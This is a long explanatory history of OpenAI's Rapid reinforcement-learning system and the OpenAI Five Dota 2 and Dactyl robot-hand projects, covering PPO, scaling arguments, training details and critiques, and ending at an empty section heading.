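# OpenAI's shared reinforcement learning system: Rapid, OpenAI Five and Dactyl

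## OpenAI's bet on scaled reinforcement learning, 2016 to early 2018

Rapid was a software system that the AI company OpenAI built to train programs by trial and error on thousands of processors at once. OpenAI used it to train OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that in April 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight to destroy each other's base. It also used Rapid for Dactyl, a robot hand that learned in simulation to turn objects in its fingers. Both projects used the same learning algorithm and training code. They also grew out of the same bet that fairly simple learning methods, with enough computing power, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

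That bet took shape between early 2016 and early 2018, largely around a smaller program that played Dota one against one.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program receives an observation (in Dota, a long list of numbers for positions, health and so on), picks an action, and eventually gets a reward, a number that scores how things went. The part that picks the action is called the policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), which described OpenAI Five, defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability for each possible action. In practice the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

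A program rewarded only for winning gets that reward once a game, after thousands of actions, with little indication of which ones mattered. OpenAI therefore also rewarded its Dota programs for things that players track, such as kills and "last hits" (killing blows on the computer-controlled soldiers, or creeps, which bring gold). In a test described in the post *OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2018), a one-against-one program whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly, though it still reached the level of a semi-professional.

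In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does and it doesn't need a library of human games. But a program that plays only against its current version can drift into a narrow style and lose the ability to beat other opponents. To avoid this, OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

All this takes a lot of computing, which OpenAI measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Berner and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI Five took 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 6.7 × 10^22 operations.

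### Proximal Policy Optimization

The algorithm behind these projects was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO addresses a problem with reusing experience. Collecting experience takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to learn from each batch several times. But every update changes the policy, and too many updates on data collected with the old policy can wreck it.

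PPO keeps track of how far the policy has moved. For each action in the batch, let r be the probability that the new policy gives to the action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the policy would normally expect in that situation. PPO then maximizes the average, over the batch, of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

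where "clip" forces r to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is a small number such as 0.2.

Suppose an action worked out well, with A = +1, and the update has already made it 1.5 times as likely, so r = 1.5. The unclipped product is 1.5 and the clipped product is 1.2. PPO uses the smaller, so the term is 1.2, and making the action even more likely would not increase it, even if r rose to 3. The rule is deliberately asymmetric. If a bad action (A = −1) has become 1.5 times as likely, the smaller product is −1.5, so the full penalty applies and making the action less likely still improves the term.

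The clip makes a large difference to performance. Schulman and colleagues tested versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with a clip of ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no clip or other restraint averaged −0.39.

PPO suits a large cluster because it can collect experience in parallel. In its basic loop, many copies of the game run under the same frozen policy, each collects a fixed amount of experience, and the optimizer makes several passes over the pooled data. The copies don't need to communicate while they play, so more machines mean more experience for each update. PPO also keeps each update modest, which helps when some of the experience is slightly out of date, as tends to happen when thousands of machines send in data at different times. According to Berner and colleagues,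 the Dota team considered several other algorithms early on and chose PPO because it was the first to show any learning.

### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, its research leadership still considered ideas more important than scale. Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, wrote to his colleagues that working out the concepts behind AI did not sound "super hard". Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who later became chief scientist, disagreed. He replied that AI was out of reach "because we lack key ideas", and that computers might also be too slow, though nobody could tell. He said that ideas came from top people, and that massive clusters were well worth having but "play a less important role".

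OpenAI (2024) published this exchange and the Sutskever emails of June and July 2017 in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, during a lawsuit with Musk. The company chose what to release and blacked out parts of it. But the emails were written at the time, so they are better evidence of what these people believed than their later statements.

By 12 June 2017 Sutskever had reversed the order. In an update to Musk, he wrote that a lab can use its computing power to run many experiments side by side or one big experiment quickly, and that 95% of progress comes from the big, quick ones. He gave no source for the figure, which reads like a researcher's hunch. A large cluster used to help only with many small experiments, he wrote, which was why a university lab could keep up with Google. Now engineers could join hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that run neural networks, to run a single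 experiment 100 times larger than one machine could manage in similar time.

He used Dota as his example. Every Dota experiment already took more than 1,000 processor cores, even for the one-against-one game with extremely small networks. The five-against-five game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within one or two months.

The same update had a section on self-play "as a key path to AGI". Sutskever argued that competing agents always face a challenge of exactly the right difficulty because they face each other. Children find the company of other children demanding, and superintelligences would find the same among themselves. An agent can stay ahead only by getting smarter, "without bound". Simple rules can also require immensely complex strategy, so he argued that the designer gets "something out of nothing".

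This argument has a gap. Competition rewards whatever wins the game at hand, and winning a particular game may never require the ability to read a contract or design an experiment. Szymon Sidor, a research scientist on the Dota team, conceded part of the point that autumn in an interview for Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). He said that a bot learns only as much as its environment allows and does badly in situations it has never seen. For self-play to lead to general intelligence, somebody would have to build a simulated world complex enough to require it, and the skills learned there would have to carry over to the real world.

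A month later, on 12 July, Sutskever set out the whole case in an email titled "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks, among the oldest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware. He wrote that breakthroughs had historically come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their work when experiments run longer. In his view, hardware therefore determines which breakthroughs are possible at any given time, much as the size of a particle accelerator determines what physicists can discover. He asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The machines would cost up to $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run for a year. He thought the hardware for AGI itself would ultimately cost less than $10 billion.

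In the email, Sutskever still thought new ideas were needed, and he listed several that were missing: how to use knowledge of one thing to learn another, how to build curious systems, how to find deep causes, and how to cope with situations unlike anything in training. But his view of where ideas come from had changed. In 2016 he thought they came from top people, and by 2017 he expected those people to find them more or less reliably once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in a week or so. He was writing to the man he hoped would help pay, and his evidence was the history of the previous five years, which is a short period to extrapolate from.

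### The one-against-one bot

OpenAI chose Dota 2 for practical reasons. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told Y Combinator that he went down the list of popular games on the streaming site Twitch. League of Legends came first, but unlike Dota 2, it did not run on Linux or have a programming interface. One engineer, Rafał Józefowicz, spent about three months writing a bot by hand. Then, while Sidor was on holiday, Sidor's colleague Jakub Pachocki (now OpenAI's chief scientist) tried reinforcement learning, and within a week or two he had a program that beat the handwritten one.

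OpenAI later recalled that in March 2017 the agent defeated other bots but "got confused against humans". It had trained only against copies of itself. The team then randomized the units' health, speed and starting level during training, so that the copies had to learn to handle unfamiliar fights. After that the agent began to beat people. When a human tester later found a way to win consistently, the team widened the randomization and the tester started to lose. OpenAI's robotics group was using a similar technique at the same time to transfer skills from simulation to physical robots.

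The bot improved quickly over the next few months, as the timeline in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) shows. On 8 May, a tester rated above 15% of players was still improving faster than the bot. On 8 July, the bot narrowly won its first game against a semi-professional rated above 99.99% of players. In the second week of August, the team moved into a locker room under the Seattle arena hosting The International, the game's annual championship, and had the bot play professionals who came by.

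On the Monday, the professional Pajkatt lost two games and won one. He had bought a magic wand early, an item that stores up charges for healing, and the bot had never played an opponent who did so. The team added the purchase to the training games. On the Wednesday, a new version seemed broken because it lost health in the opening moments for no apparent reason. The semi-professional tester tried to exploit this and lost five games in a row. The bot had learned a baiting strategy that worked on other copies of itself. The next professional, Arteezy, was due in three hours, so the engineers had Monday's bot play the opening and the new bot play the rest. They finished 20 minutes before he arrived, and Arteezy lost 10–0. Meanwhile, the new bot kept training, and further self-play removed the baiting as the other copies learned to counter it.

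On 11 August 2017 the bot beat Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage. OpenAI announced that day, in *Dota 2* (2017), that the bot had "learned the game from scratch by self-play". This was slightly overstated. Five days later the company explained that staff had drawn up the lists of items the bot could buy and had separately trained creep blocking, an opening manoeuvre.

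The bot could also lose. OpenAI set up machines at the event, where visitors played more than 1,000 games against the bot and could try to beat it any way they liked. Some got the creeps to chase them around the map until the bot's tower fell by attrition. Others bought two cheap items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and built on the lead. A few highly skilled players landed enough spells to kill it in the first minutes. Three weeks before the event, Sutskever had told Musk that the bot was "no longer exploitable", in an update included in the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

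In 2026, Brockman testified about the role of scale in Musk's suit against OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2* (2026), he said that Pachocki trained the first bot on 16 processor cores, and that each week the team doubled the cores "and the AI got 2x better". They kept expecting the improvement to peter out, but "it never did".

This can't be literally true of the whole project. Six doublings take 16 cores to 1,024, about the scale Sutskever reported in June, but doubling every week from the first results on 1 March until the match with Dendi would have required more than 100 million cores. It is also unclear what "2x better" means for a game-playing program. In 2017 OpenAI credited the improvement to every part of the system, including new features and better algorithms, and its posts from that August don't compare the same bot at different scales. The testimony is good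 evidence of what the team came to believe, but a weak measurement of how much scale improved the bot.

### What the win showed, and what OpenAI inferred

The win showed that a published algorithm, with self-play and a lot of engineering, could go from beginner to better than the best professionals in about five months, in a game with hidden information and real-time decisions. Sidor told Y Combinator that machine-learning science had taken perhaps a few person-weeks of the project and that the rest was engineering.

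But the match was a one-on-one duel, and the first game against Dendi lasted less than ten minutes. A full match runs to about 45 minutes and needs five players to cooperate. Musk wrote on Twitter that the game was "Vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go". That comparison fits the full game much better than the duel, as Morris (2017) partly acknowledged in *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*. The day after the match, Irpan (2017) judged in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that current approaches could not solve full Dota and that the field needed new ideas.

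OpenAI was less confident in scale than its emails to Musk suggest. Jonathan Raiman, a member of the team, told Synced (2018) that before the match with Dendi, colleagues had begun to say that the same algorithm on enough computers might one day handle the full game. Yet in August 2017 the company was also proposing to start on five-against-five by imitating people, and had collected 5.8 million expert games to do so. When OpenAI Five began beating amateur teams in June 2018 with no human data, OpenAI wrote that this had happened without fundamental advances, "contrary to our own expectations". Irpan and much of OpenAI had been too pessimistic about what scale could achieve on Dota.

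No result in Dota, however good, bears much on AGI or the missing ideas in Sutskever's July email, because the bot never had to use what it learned in one domain to learn another. The inference from Dota to AGI rested partly on the record of neural networks since 2012 and partly on analogy. "You need the big computer because the brain is a big computer," Sutskever told the jury in 2026, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that inside the company the win "really felt like a moment". In January 2018 Brockman was still describing self-play among competing agents as a credible path to AGI.

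### Sutskever's forecasts

The July 2017 email also contained predictions with timelines. Within three years, by July 2020, robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AI systems should consistently win programming contests. In as little as four years, a single overnight experiment might use enough computing power to give "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", with the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive multi-agent simulation.

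None of the three predictions for 2020 had come true by then. The robotics prediction was the furthest off, because nobody has solved robotics even now. Sutskever's shorter-term forecasts for OpenAI's own robot hand were also too optimistic. On 20 July 2017 he expected the physical hand to solve a Rubik's cube that September, but it first did so in 2019.

The other two came true late. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed. In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a theorem open since 1859. This was more than six years past the deadline, though many people in 2017 would have said it would never happen. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, described the alarm that the proof caused in the industry.

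Sutskever's fourth prediction in the same sentence, that there would be convincing chatbots by 2020, came closest to being right. In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could hold a fair conversation. It had learned by predicting the next piece of text, not through competition between agents in a simulation. Brockman had already drawn attention to this approach when he spoke to Y Combinator in November 2017. He said that an OpenAI network trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had somehow learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and that a slightly smaller network had not. Nobody knew what a larger network would do, because OpenAI could not yet run one.

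## Rapid and the training of OpenAI Five, 2017 to 2019

The full game needed far more computing than the one-against-one bot, and OpenAI had expected it to also need new algorithms. In April 2019, OpenAI wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale", and that reaching and using that scale had taken up most of the research effort. Much of that effort went into Rapid, whose first version Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had written to show that large-scale computing helped reinforcement learning at all.

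### Half a minute of Dota inside Rapid

Dota runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, making about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game. The example below follows half a minute of play through the final version of Rapid, which Berner and colleagues describe.

The game ran on a rollout worker, a CPU machine that did not hold the policy. At every step, the worker sent each hero's observations, about 16,000 numbers, to a separate pool of GPUs. The GPUs ran the policy on about 60 requests at a time and sent back actions. After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of game time, the worker sent its record of those steps to an optimizer, a GPU that used the experience to update the policy. The worker then continued the same game.

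The optimizer put the record in a buffer with others and drew 120 samples at random, each 16 steps long. It used these to calculate a gradient, a list of how much and in which direction to change each of the network's parameters. All the optimizers averaged their gradients and made the same change. After 32 changes, they published a new version of the policy to a central store on Redis, a fast database. The GPUs that chose the actions checked this store frequently, so the next minute or so of the game ran under a slightly newer policy.

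At the peak, 1,536 optimizers worked together, which gives a batch of

120 samples × 16 steps × 1,536 GPUs = 2,949,120 steps.

Each update used about four and a half days of Dota play, at 7.5 steps a second, and Rapid made an update roughly every two seconds. It could do this only because tens of thousands of processor cores ran games at once. The team ran the games at half speed because each machine could then run slightly more than twice as many.

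In June 2018 the system was smaller and simpler, with 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores. The rollout workers ran both the game and the policy, and sent their experience to the optimizers through Redis. The policy was built around a 1,024-unit LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one moment to the next. The final network had 4,096 units and 159 million parameters. OpenAI trained it on 1,536 GPUs and used up to 1,440 more to compute its actions.

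### Rewards minutes away

A move in Dota may bring a reward only several minutes later. Reinforcement learning handles this delay with a discount factor, γ, a number just below 1. A reward n steps away counts for γ^n of its full value, and the half-life is the number of steps at which this falls to half. With γ = 0.998, the half-life is about 346 steps, or 46 seconds. During training, OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life to about 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes. The longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second.

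Plain PPO worked despite such long delays, although most researchers, including OpenAI's, had thought they would require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a task into sub-goals. In a later test, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent that looked about three minutes ahead and continued its training with longer horizons. Its win rate against its earlier self kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank.

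The reward for a win was 5 points, but the agent also earned points for gold, experience, health and destroyed buildings, so it rarely had to connect an action with a victory half an hour away. When the team removed these extra rewards in a small test, the agent learned much more slowly, as the one-against-one bot had, but still reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, random play scored 0, a handwritten bot about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A side rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80% of games.

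The five heroes ran on five copies of one network with no channel for messages between them. The team encouraged cooperation through the reward, with a setting called team spirit, τ. If a hero earned ρ and the team's average was ρ̄, the hero received

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

At τ = 0 each hero received only its own rewards, and at τ = 1 all five heroes shared every reward equally. Low values worked better early on, when a hero still had to learn which of its own actions were useful. OpenAI raised τ to 1 over the course of training.

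### Surgery on a trained network

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time, Dota's developer, Valve, released new versions of the game, and the team kept adding items, actions and observations. Such changes often alter the shape of the network, and the safe response is to restart training from scratch. That was impractical because changes came every week or two and each restart would have meant repeating months of training.

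In a procedure they called surgery, the engineers edited the trained network without at first changing its behavior. To add neurons to a layer, they gave the new neurons random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The next layer received exactly the same signal as before, and training could change the zero weights if the new neurons proved useful. New observations, such as a timer for the next wave of neutral creatures, also started with a weight of zero.

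This trick fails in an LSTM because the LSTM's outputs feed back into its own inputs. Setting the new weights to zero would make all the new units identical, and training could never make them differ. So when the team doubled the LSTM to 4,096 units in August 2018, it used random weights just small enough not to lower the agent's rating.

The team learned to introduce new actions gradually. A dead hero can pay to return to the game immediately, which players call buyback. A script originally made this decision. When the team handed it to the network all at once, the network used buyback worse than the script had. It then adapted its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback, and its skill dropped. After that, the team phased in new actions by raising the share of training games that used them from 0% to 100%.

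More than twenty surgeries succeeded, and one of them moved OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota eight days before its match with the world champions. But the tools couldn't easily remove anything. While debugging, one engineer set 128 leftover parameters to zero. The altered bot won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one, and nobody could explain why setting them to zero helped.

### From a handwritten bot to the world champions

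The 23 April 2018 version of OpenAI Five was the first to beat OpenAI's handwritten bot. That same day Shivon Zilis, who worked with OpenAI and kept Elon Musk informed about it, emailed him that, according to Sam Altman, five-against-five was going better than expected and the sharp rise in performance was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?* quotes the email, which came out in Musk's lawsuit.

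Zilis was passing on Altman's account of other people's opinions, so this is weak evidence of how many people worried or how much. The date is more informative, because the bot had only just beaten a script that could defeat beginners but not amateurs. The worry must have come from how fast the bot was improving rather than how well it played.

OpenAI Five kept improving. In May it split two games with a team of OpenAI employees, and in June it began to beat amateur teams. On 5 August it won two games out of three against a team of commentators and former professionals, losing the one in which the audience chose its heroes. At The International later that month, it lost both its games, one to a professional team and one to a team of Chinese veterans. In the last days before the event, the engineers had repeatedly changed the learning rate by hand, hoping for a sudden improvement. The resulting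 graph looked like a city skyline, so the team called this kind of frantic tuning "designing skyscrapers".

Between October and February OpenAI Five won all ten of its games against three professional teams. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. The estimate of 770 petaflop/s-days for OpenAI Five's training covers only the optimizers, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. The GPUs that chose actions and the processors that ran the games each accounted for roughly another 30%.

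From 18 to 21 April, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes before it had properly begun. Excluding the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99%.

### What the extra compute bought

OpenAI attributed the turnaround between the August defeats and the win over OG to "8x more training compute", which came mainly from training for longer. A second experiment makes this explanation look incomplete.

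After the match the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code, network and version of the game. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about 20% of what OpenAI Five had used, and Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. The team stopped training while Rerun was still improving. Berner and colleagues calculate that restarting after each major surgery would have stretched the ten-month project to 40 months, so surgery saved a lot of time. However, OpenAI Five, whose network had been edited many times, levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached.

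If the final run used eight times the compute of the August version, the August version had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun overtook the agent that beat the champions after using about 150. The comparison is rough, partly because Rerun trained throughout on the version of the game in which the team tested it, but it suggests that much of the eightfold increase went into working out how to build the agent, including a larger network, better observations and better settings, and that training an agent to that level of skill took much less compute.

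The team also measured how much adding machines sped up training. It compared Rerun's batch of 983,040 steps with one an eighth of the size, scaling the optimizers, rollout workers and the rest of the system in proportion. Training with the larger batch reached a given rating about 2.5 times faster, or about 1.36 times faster for each doubling of the system. Because it used eight times as many machines, it took about 3.2 times as much computing in total to reach the same skill.

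This speedup is well short of proportional. Brockman's testimony about doubling the cores concerned the one-against-one bot, but OpenAI had hoped for a linear speedup in the full game too. The test covered only early training, up to a rating of 175, and the team didn't retune the other settings for each batch size. The benefit also grew as the agents got better, so the speedup may have been closer to proportional later on. Still, adding machines helped at every size the team tried.

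More machines helped only if the data they produced was fresh. Early in the project, rollout workers played a whole game before sending back any data. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and what the optimizers learned from it was often useless or harmful, so workers in the final system sent data every half-minute of play. The team measured staleness as the number of policy versions between the one that produced the data and the one being trained on it. Data about eight versions old slowed learning significantly, even though eight versions is only a few minutes in a run of many months. OpenAI aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

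Training also slowed when the machines took turns so that no data was ever stale. That version of the system took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

Reusing data also hurt training. When the optimizers used each sample two or three times on average, training could take twice as long. When they used each sample about six times, the agent seemed to get stuck below a rating of 75, worse than the handwritten bot. PPO allows several passes over the same batch, but OpenAI got its best results in Dota by producing enough experience to use each sample only about once.

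### How general the result was

In 2018, OpenAI hoped that systems able to master complex video games would be "highly general, with applications outside of games". The agent was narrow even within Dota. It could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team had removed items that let one player control several units. Scripts bought its items, chose the order in which its heroes learned abilities and controlled the courier that delivers purchases. The agent used no human data, with the small exception that the training games randomly varied the items according to what people usually buy.

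OpenAI Five also received the state of the game as numbers instead of pixels. Rendering the screen for every training game would have taken many times more computing power, and OpenAI wanted to study strategy, not vision. The agent therefore took in every visible unit's health and position at once, while a person has to click around for some of this information. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 typical for a person.

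OpenAI tried to lift the limit on heroes and failed. The team trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks before the match with OG, but play with the new heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough to catch up. OpenAI never found out why. In early training, a pool of 80 heroes slowed learning by only about 20%. Berner and colleagues inferred from this that Rerun's resources plus a fifth more time would be enough to reach a similar level of skill, but the early-training result is weak evidence compared with the failure at 25 heroes.

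Berner and colleagues conclude with a narrower claim than OpenAI had hoped for in 2018. They hypothesize that their methods can solve any continuous, zero-sum game between two teams if hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel. Few problems outside games meet these conditions.

Rapid was more general than the agents it trained, because it could run any task written for Gym, OpenAI's standard interface for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it for Competitive Self-Play, a project on simulated wrestling and similar contests, and for a game of hide-and-seek. In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to lock boxes in place, the seekers learned to use ramps to get past the boxes, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps too. Both projects fit the narrow hypothesis. The robot hand was a better test of how general the software was, because it had no opponent.

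Outsiders could not check Rapid because OpenAI never released the code. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *SRL*, built an open-source system that likewise ran the game, the policy and the training on separate groups of machines. It reached the last stage of hide-and-seek up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported. They didn't know what hardware OpenAI had used, so the comparison doesn't show which software is better. But an academic group was able to reproduce the behaviour with the same algorithm and settings, so the result did not depend on something hidden in Rapid. They credit the extra speed partly to fresher data, which agrees with the staleness tests in Dota.

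### Chollet's objection

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that achievements like OpenAI Five bring general AI no closer. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, who must have used that ability to learn the game, but not in a machine. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores situations with a good action for each, then handles a new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data it could master any video game, but it would understand almost nothing outside what it had stored. Experimenters can therefore use more data to increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent, and OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota.

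He also called the agent "very brittle", because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The public games only partly support this. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won, though some won more than once. But a high average win rate against people who have never faced the agent doesn't show that it is hard to exploit, since a player who finds a weakness can use it again.

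Chollet's alternative is a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied to such puzzles may end up measuring skill at the puzzles. That is a problem for ARC, but it doesn't show that Dota is a good measure of intelligence.

A better reply is that OpenAI Five showed an existing algorithm could handle long delays, hidden information and teamwork together in one difficult game, when researchers had thought these required new ideas. Chollet's argument doesn't refute this finding, which is about the training method and holds even if the trained network can only play Dota. He is right, however, that it shows little about general intelligence, and OpenAI partly agreed. It wrote that the amount of experience its algorithms needed could be impractical outside simulations, and it named reducing that amount as a next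 challenge.

His distinction also matters in practice. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) had current language models learn chess, Go and Hex, and measured their final skill separately from the cost of learning. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, while GPT-5.6 Sol improved about five times as much per dollar. A match against a champion, like the one with OG, measures only final skill.

### "Complete", and then back again

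On 17 December 2018, four months before the match with OG, Altman described his plans for the project in an email to Musk, which OpenAI later published. He planned a last tournament on "an unrestricted game", after which "we'll call model-free RL complete". Model-free methods such as PPO learn which actions work without learning to predict how the world will respond. After the tournament, part of the team would return to one-against-one Dota with a method that did make such predictions.

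The last match was still played on a restricted version of the game, with only 17 heroes. Altman didn't define "complete", and he may have meant only that OpenAI had shown what it set out to show. His statement was wrong as a forecast for the field, because large-scale model-free reinforcement learning came back in language models, which now learn by trial and error to solve problems in mathematics and programming.

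Researchers have since measured how this kind of training scales. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems solved, R, to the compute used, C, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. At C_mid it scores 40%. Doubling the compute takes it to about 47%, and doubling again takes it to 52%, so more compute always helps, but by less each time.

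*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training runs stop long before a ceiling becomes visible. Over that range, a simpler rule in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. In mathematics, either curve predicted results reliably up to about twice the compute used to fit it, but predictions for programming and planning were less reliable. OpenAI was betting on much larger jumps in compute in 2017.

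Some of this comes directly from the earlier work. OpenAI used PPO, the same algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, to train the first ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of Rapid's code survives in OpenAI's current systems. Other resemblances may come from facing the same problem. In any system, if a model takes many minutes to work through an answer while the optimizers keep updating it, the answer will be stale when it arrives. The diminishing returns are similar but not directly comparable, because the Dota tests measured the time to reach a fixed rating and the newer papers measure the share of problems solved.

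OpenAI Five began with random parameters and wandered aimlessly around the map in its first games. A language model, by contrast, begins reinforcement learning after training on an enormous amount of human writing, so it can already attempt most of the problems it gets.

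## Dactyl: the same training code on a robot hand, 2018 to 2021

In July 2018, a month after OpenAI Five began beating amateur teams, OpenAI announced that Rapid had also trained a robot hand. The system, called Dactyl, turned a block in its fingers to match a target orientation. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues reported in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) that they had used OpenAI Five's distributed version of PPO "without any modifications".

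### What carried over from Dota

OpenAI Five and Dactyl shared the learning algorithm and the software that ran it across many machines, but almost everything else differed. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) lists different network architectures, environments and hyperparameters (settings such as batch size), and the reward was different too. Dactyl was trained from scratch, with no weights from OpenAI Five.

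| | OpenAI Five, June 2018 | Dactyl, July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and training code | PPO on Rapid | the same |
| Processor cores | 128,000 | 6,144 |
| Optimizer GPUs | 256 | 8 |
| Units in the LSTM | 1,024 | 512 |
| Numbers observed at each step | about 16,000 (final version) | 22 |
| Training environment | Dota 2, against copies of itself | simulated hand, no opponent |

Dactyl used 384 worker machines with 16 cores each and one machine that held all its optimizer GPUs. OpenAI Five was using about 21 times as many cores and 32 times as many GPUs.

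The Dactyl paper also shares four authors with the paper by Berner and colleagues. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor wrote the first version of Rapid, Rafał Józefowicz wrote the scripted Dota bot, and Jonas Schneider later helped build the physical robot for OpenAI's Rubik's cube project.

### Turning a block

Dactyl used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand on sale since 2005. Twenty motors pull on its tendons, and it has 24 degrees of freedom, or separate ways of moving, compared with seven for a typical robot arm. Someone placed a block in the hand's palm, and the system set a target orientation for it. Once the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the system set another.

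Every 80 milliseconds the policy received the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed. It then chose one of 11 settings for each of 20 joint movements. The hand also had touch sensors, but the team did not use them because their readings were too hard to simulate.

The basic reward at each step was

r = d_before − d_after

where d is the angle, in radians, between the block and its target. The policy also earned 5 points for reaching a target and lost 20 for dropping the block. Suppose the target is a quarter turn away, or 1.57 radians. Bringing the block within 0.4 radians earns 1.17 points for the turning and 5 for the success, or 6.17 in total, before discounting. Rocking the block back and forth earns nothing, because each turn away from the target cancels a turn towards it. A drop costs more than three of these successes earn.

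A separate neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from three ordinary cameras. The team trained it on images rendered from a million simulated moments, with random colours, lighting and camera angles. Its average error was about 5 degrees and 9 millimetres on real images, compared with 3 degrees and 3 millimetres on images from the renderer used in training. In some tests the team tracked the block with motion-tracking markers instead. Even with the network, the fingertips needed markers, so the hand sat inside a cage with 16 tracking cameras.

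### Trading computing for accurate physics

Both networks learned entirely in simulation, because PPO would have needed years of practice on a physical hand. But the simulator, MuJoCo, treats objects as rigid, so it can't reproduce soft rubber fingertips or stretching tendons, and it only approximates friction and contact. A policy can easily learn to depend on errors like these and then fail on the robot.

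OpenAI used domain randomization, which means varying the simulation so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator multiplied the masses of the block and the hand's parts by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. It also added sensor noise, delayed some motors and occasionally pushed the block.

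The policy couldn't observe friction or weight directly, so it needed a memory to infer them from how the block moved. The LSTM did this to some extent. After five seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell with 80% accuracy from the LSTM's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Randomization made the task much slower to learn. Without it, the policy learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated experience, which took Rapid 1.5 hours. Reaching the same performance with full randomization took about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours. At the same rate per machine, a single worker would have needed more than two years. Domain randomization therefore replaced an unsolved physics problem with a need for more computing, which OpenAI already had the software to handle.

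Accurate modelling still mattered. The engineers recorded the real hand's movements and adjusted 264 parameters of the simulated hand to match them. They then centred many of the randomisation ranges on those values. OpenAI said in its announcement that Dactyl worked "without physically-accurate modeling of the world", which is true but omits this careful measurement.

### Results on the physical hand

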